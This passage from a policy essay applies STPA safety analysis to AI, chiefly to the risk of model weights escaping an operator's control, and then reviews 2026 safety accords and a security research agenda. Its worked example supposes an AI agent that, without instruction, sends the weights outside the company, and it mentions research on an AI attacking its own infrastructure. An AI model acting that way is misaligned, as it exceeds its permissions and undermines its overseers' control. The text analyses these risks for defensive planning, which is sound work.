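6. Look for causal scenarios, meaning the ways in which somebody or something might come to give an unsafe command or fail to carry out a safe one.

The control structure includes managers and regulators as well as machines. VTT, a Finnish research organisation, describes it as a hierarchy with the more powerful elements nearer the top. Each controller relies on a picture of whatever it controls, and many accidents happen because that picture is wrong. A missile crew might shoot down a friendly aircraft because they mistake it for an enemy. A broken transponder or an enemy's deception could cause that mistake, and the crew would give the same wrong command in either case.

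STPA-Sec, the security version of the method, differs only at the last step, where the analyst adds deliberate actions to the possible causes. *SAFE and Secure* describes another way to combine the two fields. It also separates the effects of an error from its cause, but it focuses on individual components.

### When model weights get out

Suppose a company runs a powerful model only on its own servers. It wants to avoid two losses. People could suffer serious harm from a copy of the model that nobody can monitor or withdraw, and hospitals that depend on the model could lose their service. One hazard that could lead to the first loss is that the model's weights exist outside the operator's control. The constraint is therefore that no usable copy may leave the systems that the operator controls. (Tiered access depends on this constraint, and a developer that publishes its weights gives it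 up on purpose.)

In the control structure, the board sets the policy, a security team decides who and what may move the weights, and an access system enforces those decisions on the servers. Logs and alerts go back up the structure. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives four ways a command can cause a hazard, and each has an equivalent here.

| How a command causes the hazard | Example |
|---|---|
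| Somebody or something gives it when they shouldn't | The access system approves a transfer to a machine outside the company |
| Nobody gives it when it is necessary | Nobody orders a suspicious transfer to stop |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The order to stop arrives after the copy has left |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | Temporary permission for a repair stays open after the repair |

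The analyst then asks how each of these could happen. A transfer might be wrongly approved because an engineer listed an outside machine as internal by mistake, or because a thief deceived the access system into treating them as an authorised employee. In both cases the system acts on false information, but only the thief supplies it deliberately. Alternatively, an AI agent with real permission to move files might send the weights to the wrong place without being instructed to. The access system then correctly identifies who is asking, and the mistake was made higher up, by whoever gave the agent more permission than its task required.

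All three causes break the same constraint, but only the agent's action would be a control incident under the US government's October practices. Some safeguards work against all three because they protect the weights no matter who or what moves them.

| Safeguard | Configuration error | Thief | Uninstructed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep few copies, and let few people and programs reach them | Helps | Helps | Helps |
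| Limit how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Require approval from someone the requester can't control | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Ask engineers to confirm risky changes to settings | Helps | No effect | No effect |
| Threaten thieves with prosecution or retaliation | No effect | Helps | No effect |
| Reward the model in training for stopping at a limit | No effect | No effect | Helps |

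Shared safeguards are usually the best place to start, but the next dollar is sometimes better spent on a measure against a single threat. Suppose the yearly chance of the weights getting out is 2% through a configuration error, 1% through an agent and 3% through theft, or about 6% in total. The company can afford either a shared safeguard that halves all three risks or an anti-theft measure that cuts theft by 90%. The shared safeguard lowers the total to 3%, and the anti-theft measure to 3.3%. But if the chance of theft is 6%, the total starts at 9%, and the anti-theft measure is better (3.6% against 4.5%).

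Young and Leveson are right that the company can write the constraint without considering intent, but it has to consider intent when deciding what to spend money on. STPA doesn't supply the probabilities for that decision, so the company still has to estimate what thieves will do and faces all the difficulties Brown and Cox described.

Intent also affects what to do after the constraint fails. After a configuration error, the company should remove the exposed copy and check whether anyone downloaded it. After a theft, it should warn the authorities and assume it will never get the copy back. If an agent moved the weights, the company needs to find the machine that holds them and check whether other agents running on the same model have done the same.

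The method also helps when the two aims conflict. An engineer might want copies of the weights in five cities so that a fire in one data centre doesn't cut off the hospitals, but each copy is another target for a thief. If the company lists loss of service and theft together, it can notice the conflict before it builds the data centres and perhaps settle on two well-guarded copies.

### Pacemakers and reactors

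Young and Leveson reported that STPA had found the same accident scenarios as older methods, along with many in which no component had failed, and had apparently taken less work. These results are encouraging, though Leveson invented the method. In 2014, there was much less evidence for the security version. It had shown promise in case studies, but a formal comparison with red teams was still under way.

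In *Security informed safety*, Netkachova and Bloomfield sum up the case for integration as "if it's not secure, it's not safe". They also warn that cyber threats greatly change the traditional pace of engineering. A safety engineer may spend years establishing that a design is sound and then want it left unchanged, while a security specialist wants to change it as soon as someone finds a flaw.

Pacemakers are a good example. In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a software update for Abbott pacemakers, about 465,000 of which were in use in the United States. The old software had a flaw that could let someone nearby send the device unauthorised commands. There were no known cases of an attacker harming a patient this way. But earlier updates suggested that about 0.003% of the devices would stop working completely during the update, or about 14 if every patient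 had it. The FDA told patients to discuss with their doctors whether to update. For the patients who depended most on their pacemakers, it advised doctors to consider doing the update where a temporary pacemaker was available.

Integration worked reasonably well here, because the regulator considered both the danger of an attack and the danger of the fix. It would have been easier before the pacemakers were implanted. The 2022 US law on medical-device cybersecurity requires makers of new internet-capable devices to include a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities when they apply for approval. Many older devices remain in use without such a plan.

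Nuclear regulators have tried a more modest approach, in which safety and security keep their own specialists and rules as long as each side checks the other's changes. A 2009 rule of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plant operators to look for harmful effects on both safety and security before they change equipment, procedures or guards' duties. A new barrier that slows attackers, for example, might also slow a technician who has to reach a valve in an emergency. If the operator finds a conflict, it must tell the staff concerned and address it. Serious nuclear accidents and acts of sabotage are so rare that it is hard to say how many the rule has prevented.

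### Which aim gets the money

A common worry is that if the two aims are merged, the better-funded one will crowd out the other. A single programme has one budget and one director, and ministers may find it easier to pay for defences against spies than for studies of how often a chatbot misleads patients. When the UK institute changed its name, it gained a criminal misuse team and lost its work on bias. In Leveson's terms, ministers took harm from bias off the list of losses before the analysis began, and no later step would put it back.

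The weights example makes integration look easier than it often is, because both traditions share the goal of keeping the weights where they are. Securing the server does not stop a model from telling a patient to take the wrong dose. Singhal similarly notes that a developer can follow a company framework "to the letter while the system it governs remains unsafe".

The evidence for crowding out is fairly thin. The UK institute remained responsible for risks that models pose without a malicious user, and its change of remit doesn't show that money moved from accidents to attacks. Security money can also pay for safety. A company that fears foreign spies will readily limit how much data can leave its servers, and the same limit will also constrain an AI agent that tries to send data out. With medical devices, regulators at first neglected protection against attackers rather than accidents.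 A sensible compromise is to share the controls but keep separate lists of losses, risk thresholds and spending figures for each aim, so that outsiders can see if one is getting less attention.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

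- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

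This is close to one of Leveson's control structures, and it puts misuse and uninstructed behaviour under the same controls. The second layer alone would be an improvement at many companies, since Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 they assessed a score of zero for internal audit. But the structure stops at the company's own board, and Leveson would add a regulator above it. Basu (2026) summarised the accord's terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

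The accord had no dates at first. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own employees to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Say which technical safety controls it plans to introduce, and when |
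| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check that the company is complying |

The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before they need any standards for the audits. The auditors can start by examining existing controls, but they have no deadline for finishing. Press accounts of the accord also mention no risk threshold, no duty to publish the audits and no specific protection against theft of model weights. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start", and its text allows for turning the measures into law later. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks.

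Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signed six weeks later, gives outside authorities a larger role. Its signatories promise to comply with standards that national authorities set or recognise, and they plan a common framework for evaluating both dangerous misuse and loss of control. Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use, and all signatories promise to share information about serious incidents. Nine governments and nine companies signed, but the United States and China didn't. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the declaration and the accord. The declaration has no deadlines or numerical risk thresholds either.

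### The security agenda

*AI Security Priorities*, the 2026 research agenda, covers the weights example much more thoroughly. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should work on, and a workshop helped refine the results. The participants rated a national strategy for deterring foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI most important. That strategy would do nothing about a configuration error or an agent. But detailed permissions for what agents may do came third, and these would address the mistake behind the agent's transfer. The participants also chose special hardware to protect weights from theft or misuse, and formal proofs that a system can't take certain dangerous actions, such as sending data out without permission.

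Participants ranked sharing information about incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. One unusual item, studying how an advanced AI system might attack the infrastructure it runs on, ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. Here security specialists are applying their methods to a problem that AI safety researchers have long worried about, one that involves no outside attacker.

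Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and security audits, and some of the recommendations would expand its market. They disclose this, and RAND gave independent reviewers the disclosure and asked them to look for bias. None of the ten most important items concerns how often a model fails in ordinary use, which is a bigger limitation for anyone who wants one policy for both aims. A hospital could buy a model from a developer that had done all ten and still not know how many urgent messages the model would label as routine.
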